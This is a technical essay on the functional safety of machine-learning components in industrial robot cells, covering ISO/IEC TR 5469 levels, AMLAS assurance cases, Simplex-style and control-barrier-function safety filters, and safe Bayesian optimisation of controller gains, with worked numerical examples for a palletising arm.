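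The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on whether somebody can find methods that reduce the risk enough, so two competent assessors could classify the same detector differently. The Class II entry is also the same at all five levels, so a developer has to work out how much stricter A1 should be than C.

### Three components classified

A learned task controller for the palletising arm probably belongs at Level C, even though the protective stop works without it, which suggests Level D. The example TR 5469 gives for Level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the system has to act. A controller that swings the arm towards the aisle will trigger more protective stops than one that keeps it over the pallet, and one that lifts two cartons together also changes the stopping distance. To argue for Level D, the integrator would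 need to enforce limits on speed, load and reach outside the model. The choice of level matters most for a controller that adjusts its acceleration after each carton, because Level C rules that out.

A published example shows how easily developers can settle on Level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads, to help operators understand the situation. It puts the model at Level D because a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function, and it notes that this level permits online updating. Although the shutdown system looks independent, operators who see a reassuring forecast may wait longer before they intervene, so the shutdown system would have to act more often. The example in TR 5469 puts a model with that effect at Level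 C.

For a learned person detector with a laser scanner as backup, the level depends on how the designer combines the two. If the scanner alone achieves PL d and the network can only add stops, the detector fits Level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. The same network with the same parameters is at A1 if it can cancel the scanner's stops. Oddly, a Class III network that could only add stops would have no route to acceptance at Level C, although the cell would be no more dangerous with it than without it.

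A learned detector on its own is at Level A1, and a developer has to show that it belongs in Class II. TR 5469 works through a similar case, a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network turns the robot's camera images into a map of distances, and ordinary software checks the map for obstacles and triggers a protective stop if it finds one. TR 5469 rates the network A1 and Class II, on the grounds that developers can find methods for each property it needs, such as robustness to an ageing camera. It gives this analysis for only one property, whether the network can be verified. The criteria include test plans, independently reviewed results and a rule for when to stop testing, but no limit on how often the network may fail. A supplier who cites this example as approval for a detector would be claiming too much.

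In the prototype by Huang and colleagues, the detector is at A1. Their language model seems to fit B1 best, since it only helped draft a rule that now stops the robot automatically.

### Documents that might fill the gap

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are now turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They first planned a single document, but in May 2024 they dropped that project and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* in separate parts. Part 1 is to contain the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, gives the scope as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Developers are meant to use Part 1 with existing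 functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a British notice of the proposal. According to another BSI notice, the work includes specific details on machine learning and covers in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

Part 3 will contain examples of application. ISO/IEC circulated it as a committee draft, and the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies can still change a text substantially after that stage, so a supplier who designs a detector to the draft may have to redo some of the work. There is also no harmonised AI standard under EU law that the supplier could use instead.

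ISO/TR 22100-5 is a 2021 technical report that accompanies ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment. It explains how machine designers can consider hazards from machine learning in the ordinary risk assessment, provided the application is designed to act within specified limits. A gripping model that may only choose among tested grips would qualify. The report excludes applications designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI in safety systems, including safety-related sensors, so it doesn't cover the person detector.

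### Building an assurance case for the detector

Without a finished standard, the supplier can make an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is usually drawn as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and test results or other documents at the bottom. TR 5469 suggests using one to show that meeting the criteria for a model makes the risk acceptable.

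The best-known method for assuring machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. In each of its six stages, the developers produce part of the safety argument and the documents that support it. Suppose a team applies it to the person detector in the palletising cell, with the separation distance set to 1.58 metres so that the cell can tolerate three missed frames.

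**Scoping.** The team begins with the requirement for the whole cell, that the arm must stop before anyone can touch it. At this distance, the detector must therefore find a person by the fourth frame after they cross the line. The team also describes the conditions in which the detector will work, including the January light and the maintenance jobs.

**Safety requirements.** Next the team turns this into requirements it can measure on images. AMLAS asks for both performance and robustness requirements. A performance requirement might be that the network never misses a person in four consecutive frames, and a robustness requirement might be that this holds for people who are kneeling or half hidden.

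The image data has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Suppose the team distinguishes five postures, four kinds of clothing, four kinds of lighting, three degrees of cover and four distances, which makes 960 combinations. Pairwise coverage, one of the methods TR 5469 describes, requires every two values from different categories, such as kneeling and low sun, to appear together at least once. Twenty-five well-chosen combinations are enough for that. But posture, clothing and cover alone can combine in 60 ways, so at least 35 of those would never appear, and these could easily include a worker in a grey coat kneeling behind a pallet.

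**Model learning.** The developers choose a type of network, train it, and record their reasons. They probably train dozens of versions and keep the one that scores best on their internal test images. Some of that version's lead will be luck, so its score probably overstates how well it will perform on new images.

To verify the network, people who did not develop it test it on images the developers have not seen. For the person detector, they would also run tests with staged approaches to the real robot arm.

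**Deployment.** Finally, the team installs the detector and checks that its assumptions about the cell are true. If the cell's computer manages only ten frames a second instead of twenty, three missed frames take 0.3 seconds instead of 0.15. In the extra time, the worker and the arm move another 0.39 metres closer together. The arm would then hit the worker, even though every test result on the images would still be correct.

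### One claim and its weakest inference

One claim low in the tree might be that the detector finds a kneeling worker in time in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches. As evidence, the team offers 3,000 staged approaches by kneeling people with no late detections. By the rule of three, this result supports the claim with 95% confidence. The team also includes records showing that the testers were independent and that the cameras matched those in the cell.

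The weakest inference is from the staged approaches to the real ones. If 20 volunteers made 150 approaches each, the test may provide far less information than 3,000 independent approaches would, because a detector that finds a particular person once will usually find them again. In the worst case, the result depends entirely on the person, and the team has only 20 observations. If the detector missed none of the 20 people, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14% of people. The test doesn't establish this limit for maintenance workers if the volunteers were office staff in borrowed coats.

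Even if the claim is true, it may be too weak. If people approach the arm ten times an hour and one approach in a hundred is by somebody kneeling, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour from kneeling workers alone, which is a hundred times the upper limit for PL d. An assurance case at least makes this easy to see, because the claim and the limit appear in the same tree.

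### What people have done with these methods

Few developers publish complete assurance cases, and most of the public examples come from vehicles. Markus Borg and colleagues in Sweden applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians. One network detects the pedestrians, and a second rejects images too unlike the training data. The group published the whole case, including requirements that limited runs of missed frames as well as the average miss rate. They concluded that SMIRK was safe, but only within a deliberately narrow set of simulated conditions. Conditions in a real warehouse are more varied, so their work is better evidence that a team can complete the AMLAS process than that a detector can meet its requirements in a real workplace.

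Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes its lifecycle, in which developers begin the assurance argument and the safety requirements before they manage data or train a model. This order makes it harder to build the argument around whatever test results are easy to get.

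*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. It notes that if the AI system can't meet its safety requirements, developers may need to adjust them during development or even in operation. If they relax a requirement, they need to compensate with another change. For the palletising cell, the team could relax the requirement to four missed frames and enlarge the separation distance enough to keep the worker at least as safe.

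### Plausible arguments that are false

The main objection to assurance cases is that people can write a convincing one for a dangerous system. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format naturally leads to this, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

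Learned components make the problem worse because no test can settle a claim such as "the training images are complete". A team that never thought of a person standing behind a pallet can sincerely believe that claim even if no image shows such a case.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a supplier who offers only a test score also relies on an inference, that the score will hold in the warehouse. An assurance case states that inference, they argue, so the assessor can at least find it and challenge it. Assurance 2.0, the approach behind *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, makes such challenges part of the method. People writing the case also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or an inference might be false. "The volunteers were office staff" would be a defeater for the claim about kneeling workers. The team could answer it by testing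 several hundred maintenance workers, or leave it unanswered and keep the scanner.

This reply seems right, but it depends on who looks for the defeaters. A supplier's own staff have the same blind spots as the people who chose the training images, and they want to ship the product. The search is most useful when it includes someone whose job is clearing jams. If it finds a good defeater that nobody can answer, the team still lacks the evidence, even if it has documented the gap well.

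### What happens when the model changes

All of these methods work best with a frozen model. IEC 61508 lets developers modify safety software, but they have to analyse the impact, check the changed parts and everything the change affects, and sometimes validate the complete system again. A small change to a conventional program often affects only a few parts, so developers can have much less to check. Retraining affects the whole network, so they have to check all of it.

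TR 5469 accepts batch updates on similar terms. Developers should foresee what might trigger a change, such as an anomaly in service, and define a model change protocol in advance. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement through online learning undermines the evidence of safety. Its table allows only offline learning at Levels A to C, but one passage in the text is less strict and only urges very careful consideration before anyone uses a system that changes its own behavior at those levels.

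AMLAS suits a model whose training ends before deployment. After retraining, the scoping and perhaps the requirements remain valid, but the team has to repeat the data stage and every stage after it. If the developers learn which verification images the old detector got wrong and train the new one on them, the set is no longer unseen, and the verifiers need new images for a valid test.

A change to the robot cell can invalidate the safety evidence even if the model is frozen. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges how close an operator may come to a machine. If someone makes the machine faster, the old distance is no longer safe, even though the sensor readings look the same as before.

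## A fixed safety filter around a learned controller

Developers who rely on tests of a network have to repeat them after each retraining. If the learned component is only the task controller, engineers can instead leave it unverified and verify only a separate safety filter between it and the motors. The filter changes or blocks any command that would take the robot out of a defined safe region. In the palletising cell, the supplier could then retrain the gripping model every month without changing the argument for the worker's safety, which doesn't depend on the model.

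A protective stop already overrides the task controller in this way, but it can only halt the arm. A filter can also slow the arm or change its path while the job continues, so the company loses less production.

### From factory upgrades to aircraft

The idea is older than today's learned controllers. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture, which they developed to let factories install new control software without shutting down. They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to change it had stopped production. Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others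 outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails.

Simplex pairs the new controller with a simple one that engineers trust. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting programs. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, check whether the result is in order, and run the slow program if the result is wrong or late. The final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

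A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a single movement is correct. Sha's solution is to allow a command only if the simple controller could still recover after it. He gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex control program for normal flight and a second one based on the 747's control laws. Those laws had been in use for over 25 years, and the complex program should keep the aircraft within the conditions they can handle. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies Simplex to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

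Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. The pilot was the unverified controller here, but the system works the same way whether that controller is a person or software. A robot's safety filter can't rely on a stored map to locate workers as the aircraft's system does to locate the ground, because workers move.

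The aviation standard is F3269, which the standards body ASTM wrote mainly for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the current edition. It allows an aircraft to use a "complex function", such as a machine-learning autopilot, that nobody has developed to the usual aviation standards. Four other components surround this function, and developers need enough evidence for each of them:

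- An input manager checks the sensor data.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft, or both.
- A recovery function can keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- A switch hands control to the recovery function when the monitor finds a problem.

ASTM expects that developers will be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But it counts any breach of the predefined limits as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the complex function gave the bad command. The protection works only when the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can handle it.

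Engineers still use Simplex for learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it as the layer that supervises systems with these components during operation, because complete verification of realistic systems is still infeasible.

### The control barrier function

A filter needs a rule that separates safe commands from unsafe ones. A common choice is the control barrier function, in the form given in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016). It starts from a function h of the state x, which here includes the positions of the robot and the person. The safe set is all states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the palletising arm, a simple choice is h = d − 0.5 metres, where d is the distance between the arm and the worker.

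The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. It could do this by never letting h fall at all, but then the arm could not move towards anyone, even from ten metres away. Ames and colleagues use a looser condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary of the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on it. If α(h) = γh, with a fixed gain γ, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). This lower bound stays above zero when h(0) is positive, so a robot that starts inside the safe set and always meets the condition stays inside.

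The next step turns this into a limit on commands. For many robots, engineers can write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command and f(x) describes how the state changes without one. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, so the condition is linear in u. The filter then solves this problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h)

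Here u_task is the command from the task controller, and the solution is the permitted command nearest to it. If u_task is already permitted, the filter passes it on unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear limits, and computers can solve small ones hundreds of times a second. Ames and colleagues applied the method to cruise control, where a car slows below its desired speed if it would otherwise get too close to the car in front.

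Suppose the gain for the palletising arm is 2 per second and the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm approaches the worker at speed v, h falls at v + 1.6, and the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.5) − 1.6.

| Distance d | h | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | Approach at up to 1.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 m | Stand still or back away |
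| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | Back away at 0.6 m/s or faster |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Back away at 1.6 m/s or faster |

If the task controller commands an approach at 1.0 metre per second, the filter allows that speed when the robot is 2.0 metres from a person and cuts it to 0.4 metres per second at 1.5 metres.

### When no command is permitted

When the worker is closer than 1.3 metres, the arm has to back away to meet the barrier condition, and at half a metre it has to retreat as fast as the worker walks. An arm on a fixed base soon runs out of room, and its motors limit its speed. If it can retreat at no more than 0.5 metres per second, then below 1.05 metres no command meets both the barrier condition and the speed limit. The quadratic program is then infeasible, meaning it has no solution.

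A second worker can cause the same problem. With one worker 1.0 metre away on the left, the arm has to move right at 0.6 metres per second or faster. If another worker is walking towards the arm from 1.3 metres away on the right, the arm must not move right at all.

The example also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. When the worker and the arm approach each other at 3.0 metres per second, the permitted speed falls by 6 metres per second every second. The palletising arm, which needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1.0 metre per second, can brake at only about half that rate. If it starts braking from 1.4 metres per second at a distance of 2.0 metres, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it stops 0.73 metres from the worker instead of 1.3. Engineers therefore include the arm's speed and braking in h, so that the filter slows the arm earlier.

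For some systems, engineers can work out in advance where the program has a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when both the dynamics and the safety limits are linear. An arm with several joints near a moving person is more complicated, so its filter needs a fallback in case the program has no solution.

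The usual fallback for an arm is to brake as hard as possible and stand still. This may not keep h above zero, because a worker who keeps walking will cross the half-metre line and may bump into the arm. But bumping into a stationary arm is much less dangerous than being hit by a moving one, and speed and separation monitoring only requires the arm to be at rest before contact. Backing away could also push the arm into somebody behind it. (A walking robot may fall over if it stops, so it needs a different fallback.)

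### A filter built from ISO 10218

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built a filter for speed and separation monitoring. Their h is the smallest distance they predict between person and robot while the robot brakes to a standstill, minus a margin of 0.25 metres. They assume a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and that the person's acceleration stays constant until the robot stops.

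They tested it on a UR10e, a six-jointed arm, hung from the ceiling and repeatedly picking up and placing objects. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor checked the position. In simulation, they compared three controllers for 15,000 seconds each, using the same recorded human movements. The first was a conventional external module, which kept the arm on its path and slowed it on the assumption that the person was approaching at a constant 1.6 metres per second. The second was a barrier filter that let the arm leave its path to avoid the person. The third used the same barrier but also slowed the arm's progress along the path and limited how far it could stray.

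| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average pace (planned pace = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional external module | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Barrier filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
| Barrier with path control | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

Parma and colleagues emphasise that path control reduced the average path error by 63%. That figure compares the two barrier versions in simulation, where the error fell from 3.8 to 1.4 centimetres. On the real robot, it fell by about half, from 2.3 to 1.1 centimetres. It is unclear how much the limit on straying contributed, because its published value for the first two joints is 4.43 radians, about 70% of a full turn. A limit that loose would hardly constrain the arm, so the value may be a misprint.

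The gain over the conventional module is much larger, at 19 times as many laps, and probably comes mostly from replacing a worst-case assumption about the person with a measurement. If the camera misjudges how fast the person is speeding up, the barrier versions lack the margin that the conventional module would have.

Parma and colleagues use "compliance" to mean that they derived h from the stopping-distance calculations for speed and separation monitoring. They report no outside assessment or performance level, and their software ran in Python on a desktop processor. In the test on the real robot, h sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person approached faster than predicted and the arm could not reverse immediately. They call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger margin. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees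 safety" therefore holds only if the person moves as predicted and the arm can respond in time.

The task controller in these tests wasn't learned either. In principle this makes no difference to a filter, but the version with path control works by slowing the arm along a planned path. If a learned controller chooses each small movement as it goes, there may be no such path. The engineer would then have only the free barrier filter, which made the arm miss more than a third of its waypoints and sent it into the operator's workspace.

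### Predictive and learned filters

Finding a suitable h for a whole robot, with its braking limits, can be difficult. A predictive filter instead searches for a safe plan while the robot runs. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) gives the basic procedure. At each control step, the filter looks for a series of commands that could follow the learned controller's command and bring the robot to a known safe state, such as a standstill. If it finds one, it lets the controller's command through and keeps the plan. If not, it carries out the next step of the last plan it found, which still leads to safety. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends this to nonlinear systems whose models come partly from data.

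If the palletising arm's filter runs 50 times a second, a stop that takes 0.3 seconds needs a plan of at least 15 steps. The filter has to calculate such a plan at every control step, so it usually needs more computing power than a barrier function. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, points out that they allow or block the task controller's command based only on whether the backup manoeuvre would work afterwards. If the backup is a hard stop, the filter may block a command even though the arm could have stayed safe by swinging aside.

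Predictive filters also need an accurate model of the robot. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They propose a second calculation with softer limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

Researchers have also begun to train filters from data, which helps with robots that have too many joints for exact methods. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a trained network scores how safe each action is. The filter adjusts the task controller's action in a fixed number of small steps to find a nearby one that scores as safe, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. *FAITH* (2026) trains the scoring network, the fallback and the filter from stored experience.

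A learned filter may be the only practical option for some robots, but it defeats much of the purpose of a filter, which is to give engineers a small layer they can verify. It is another neural network that can be wrong even when nothing is broken. Under TR 5469, a learned filter that provides the safety function would be at Level A1, the same as a learned person detector. Its developers could freeze it while the task controller changes, but they would still need evidence for the frozen version.

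### What the guarantee depends on

A hand-written filter can also fail even if its mathematics is correct, because it relies on a sensor to locate the worker. If the sensor places the worker 10 centimetres too far away, the filter in the example lets the arm move 0.2 metres per second too fast. If the detector misses the worker, the filter does not slow the arm for them.

The filter also needs a correct model of how the arm moves. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, but this is true only if the model of the arm's motion remains valid. If a change to the gripping model makes the arm lift two cartons at once and its braking falls from 3.3 to 2.0 metres per second squared, a stop from 1.0 metre per second takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3. The worker and the arm then move 0.42 metres closer together than the filter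 allows for, unless a separate load limit prevents the double lift.

Engineers often allow for an imperfect model by assuming that its error stays below some bound. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, did this in a predictive filter for a small drone. The largest error they measured on the real drone was 0.1267, but because there were many outliers, they set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. That may be reasonable for a drone in a laboratory, but for a robot near a worker it would mean that the guarantee fails in conditions the engineers have already seen.

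The filter also has to finish its calculation on time. In the tests by Parma and colleagues, the controller ran 500 times a second and missed its two-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour. Each time it missed, the robot repeated its previous command. A single late result hardly matters, because a worker and an arm approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second move only about 5 millimetres closer in two milliseconds. As with missed frames, the danger is many late results in a row, which the average rate does not show.

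Finally, the guarantee covers only the hazards written into h. Hobbs and colleagues define safety by a list of limits on the system's state, so a filter can keep the robot within every limit while something not on the list injures the worker. If the gripper holds a knife that sticks out 0.3 metres beyond the point from which the filter measures d, the half-metre margin shrinks to 0.2 metres. The calculation also doesn't distinguish between a knife and a padded joint.

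A dropped carton is harder to deal with because h = d − 0.5 does not account for the grip. The filter can even cause the drop, since braking as hard as possible may shake a badly held carton loose. An engineer could limit acceleration while the arm carries a load, but this would conflict with the need to brake hard for a person, and the quadratic program might then have no solution. It would be better to use a gripper strong enough to hold the heaviest permitted carton during a full stop, and to check the grip before the arm speeds up.

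Hobbs and colleagues recommend run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it. This seems right for robots, since a controller that grips well and avoids people will cause fewer accidents of kinds that nobody listed in advance.

### When the controller relies on the filter

A controller trained without a safety filter may keep commanding the same unsafe movement after a filter is added, and the filter corrects it each time. Engineers call the resulting jerky motion chattering. One remedy is to keep the filter on during training, so that the controller learns how the filtered robot behaves.

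Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on simulated drones that had to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were slightly tighter than the path, so a drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Some trained without the filter. Others trained with it and lost some reward whenever it corrected them, and the researchers varied the weight of this penalty. The maximum score was 250.

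| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Training with the filter improved the scores and cut violations during training from 82.8% of steps to about 0.2%. With a small penalty, the controller could barely fly the path once the filter was off. With a penalty weight of 10, it flew as well without the filter as with it. Every controller still broke the limits when the filter was off, so a good score does not show that a controller has learned to be safe.

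*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training under a filter need not reduce long-run performance. The proof requires a filter that prevents every failure and intervenes only when necessary, and the same filter must stay on after training. The researchers confirmed the result in simulation. The result addresses the concern that filters make robots worse at their jobs, but because the proof assumes that the filter works, it can't show that any particular filter is safe.

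Reliance on the filter also makes its failure more dangerous. The filter could fail for an hour without anyone getting hurt if the task controller hardly ever commands an unsafe movement, but the same failure could injure someone within a second if the controller has learned to move toward the worker and let the filter turn the arm away. A supplier can reduce the reliance with a larger penalty in training, and an integrator can log how often the filter intervenes and investigate any increase after an update.

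The integrator also has to be careful when changing the filter. Suppose a new tool requires a margin of 0.8 metres instead of 0.5. When the approaching worker is 1.6 metres away, the arm must now stand still, whereas the old filter let it approach at 0.6 metres per second. A controller trained with the old filter may keep commanding that approach, and the arm may chatter until the supplier retrains the controller with the new margin.

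## A controller that tunes itself while the machine runs

A supplier who retrains a controller can test the new version before anyone works near it, but a controller that learns online tries new settings on the real machine, and some of them may be bad. The palletising arm's controller has a gain, a number that sets how strongly it corrects position errors. If the gain is too low, the arm lags behind its planned path, and if it is too high, the arm overshoots and starts to shake. Engineers often still tune such gains by hand on the real machine. A single trial can take minutes and stress the hardware, according to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024).

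Bayesian optimisation automates the search for controller settings and needs few trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that used it to tune parameters on real hardware. The ordinary version tries whatever setting seems most useful, even if that setting might make the machine unstable. Safe Bayesian optimisation aims to avoid bad settings during the search as well as in the final choice.

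### Predicting a setting before trying it

The method needs a score for each setting, which a computer calculates after a test movement, and a threshold below which a setting counts as unsafe. It also needs one setting that engineers already know to be safe. From the scores so far, a Gaussian process predicts the score of every other setting. This is a statistical model that treats the unknown scores as jointly normally distributed, with a stronger correlation between settings that are closer together. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the scores at gains a and a′. A common choice is

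k(a, a′) = s² exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the scores. The length scale ℓ sets how far the gain must change before the score at one gain reveals little about the score at the other. Given a list of measured scores y, the predicted score μ and its variance σ² at gain a are

μ(a) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here k lists the covariances between gain a and the measured gains, K contains the covariances among the measured gains, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The standard deviation σ is small near a measured gain and grows with distance from it.

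The algorithm then calculates a lower confidence bound on each gain's score, μ(a) − βσ(a), and treats the gain as safe if the bound is at or above the threshold. A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious. It narrows the safe gains to those that could be the best and those that could, if they score well, let it classify more gains as safe. It tries the one of these with the most uncertain score, adds the result to its data and repeats the calculation.

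Suppose the palletising arm may use gains in steps of 0.4, gain 2.0 is known to be safe, and the threshold is 0. The engineer sets s and ℓ to 1, the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, and β to 2. The first test, at gain 2.0, scores 1.0. At 2.4 the model predicts 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.40, which gives a lower bound of about 0.12, so the algorithm may try that gain. At 2.8 the prediction is 0.72, also well above the threshold, but the standard deviation is 0.69 and the lower bound is −0.66, so the algorithm may not try that gain yet.

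| Test | Gain | Predicted range | Measured score | Gains that count as safe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Known to be safe | 1.0 | 1.54 to 2.46 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.12 to 1.70 | 1.3 | 1.55 to 3.23 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.06 to 2.21 | 0.4 | 1.59 to 3.31 |

After three tests, the best gain found is 2.4, and 3.6 is still outside the safe range. The second test extended the safe range a long way because the score had risen and, under the model, a smooth curve is unlikely to turn sharply downwards.

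That expectation comes from the length scale, which the engineer chose before the first test. With a length scale of 0.5, the algorithm would have classified only gains from 1.77 to 2.23 as safe after the first test, and it would have stayed at 2.0. With a length scale of 1, it tries 3.2 on the third test, even if the real arm starts to shake violently at 3.0.

### From a small drone to robot arms

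*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) was the first paper to apply the method to a real robot. The experiment used a modified version of SafeOpt, the original safe algorithm, to tune two gains of a small four-rotor drone that had to move one metre to the side. Overhead cameras tracked the drone during each five-second test. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, some of which would certainly have caused a crash, and it started from a pair that was stable but performed poorly. In 30 tests it found a pair that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and no test fell below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with an unstable pair, because the model was most uncertain there.

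A year later, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) showed how much safety depends on what the score measures. The same researchers tuned a different controller and at first defined safety by tracking accuracy alone. Aggressive settings scored well but amplified measurement noise, and the researchers aborted the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe range before it broke that limit.

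They also had the drone fly in a circle at 1 metre per second and used the results to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second. To do this, they gave the model speed as an extra input, so that tests at low speed informed its predictions for higher speeds. The palletising arm would probably need the carton's weight as an extra input, since a gain that suits a light carton may make the arm overshoot with a heavy one.

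Later researchers tuned robot arms. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) compared SafeOpt with a newer algorithm, Colsafe, on a real Franka arm. Both algorithms tuned three numbers that set how stiffly the arm holds its path in each direction. They started from the manufacturer's values and could choose anything from 0 to 1.2 times those values. The score rewarded accurate tracking, and a separate constraint was meant to keep the arm from hitting an obstacle. Colsafe improved the score faster. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), another algorithm tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka arm without ever violating the safety limit, although the best settings lay close to it.

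In all of these experiments, a safe setting was one that kept the machine from crashing, shaking, straying from its path or hitting an obstacle. Meeting these criteria does not ensure that a worker is protected. For example, a gain that tracks the path perfectly could still change how far the arm travels during a protective stop. TR 5469 allows only offline learning for a controller that affects the safety functions, so an integrator who follows it would have to tune the arm in a locked, empty cell, freeze the settings, and measure the stopping distance again before anyone goes in.

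Even then the result may not last, because the scores apply to the arm as it was on the day of the test, and gearbox wear can later make a safe gain unsafe. Stenger and colleagues treat such changes as a separate problem, in which the algorithm has to track an optimum that changes over time.

### A bound that engineers cannot know

The quadrotor experiments used a β of 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each test, not over the whole run. A normally distributed score falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3% of the time. In the worst case, if 30 tests were all right at the safety limit and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be about 50%.

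To guarantee safety for the whole run, β has to come from a theorem. One version gives

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

where δ is the permitted probability that the confidence bounds fail at any point in the run, R limits the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance assumed in the model. B is an upper bound on the norm of the true score function, a number that depends on the kernel and is larger for functions with sharp bends.

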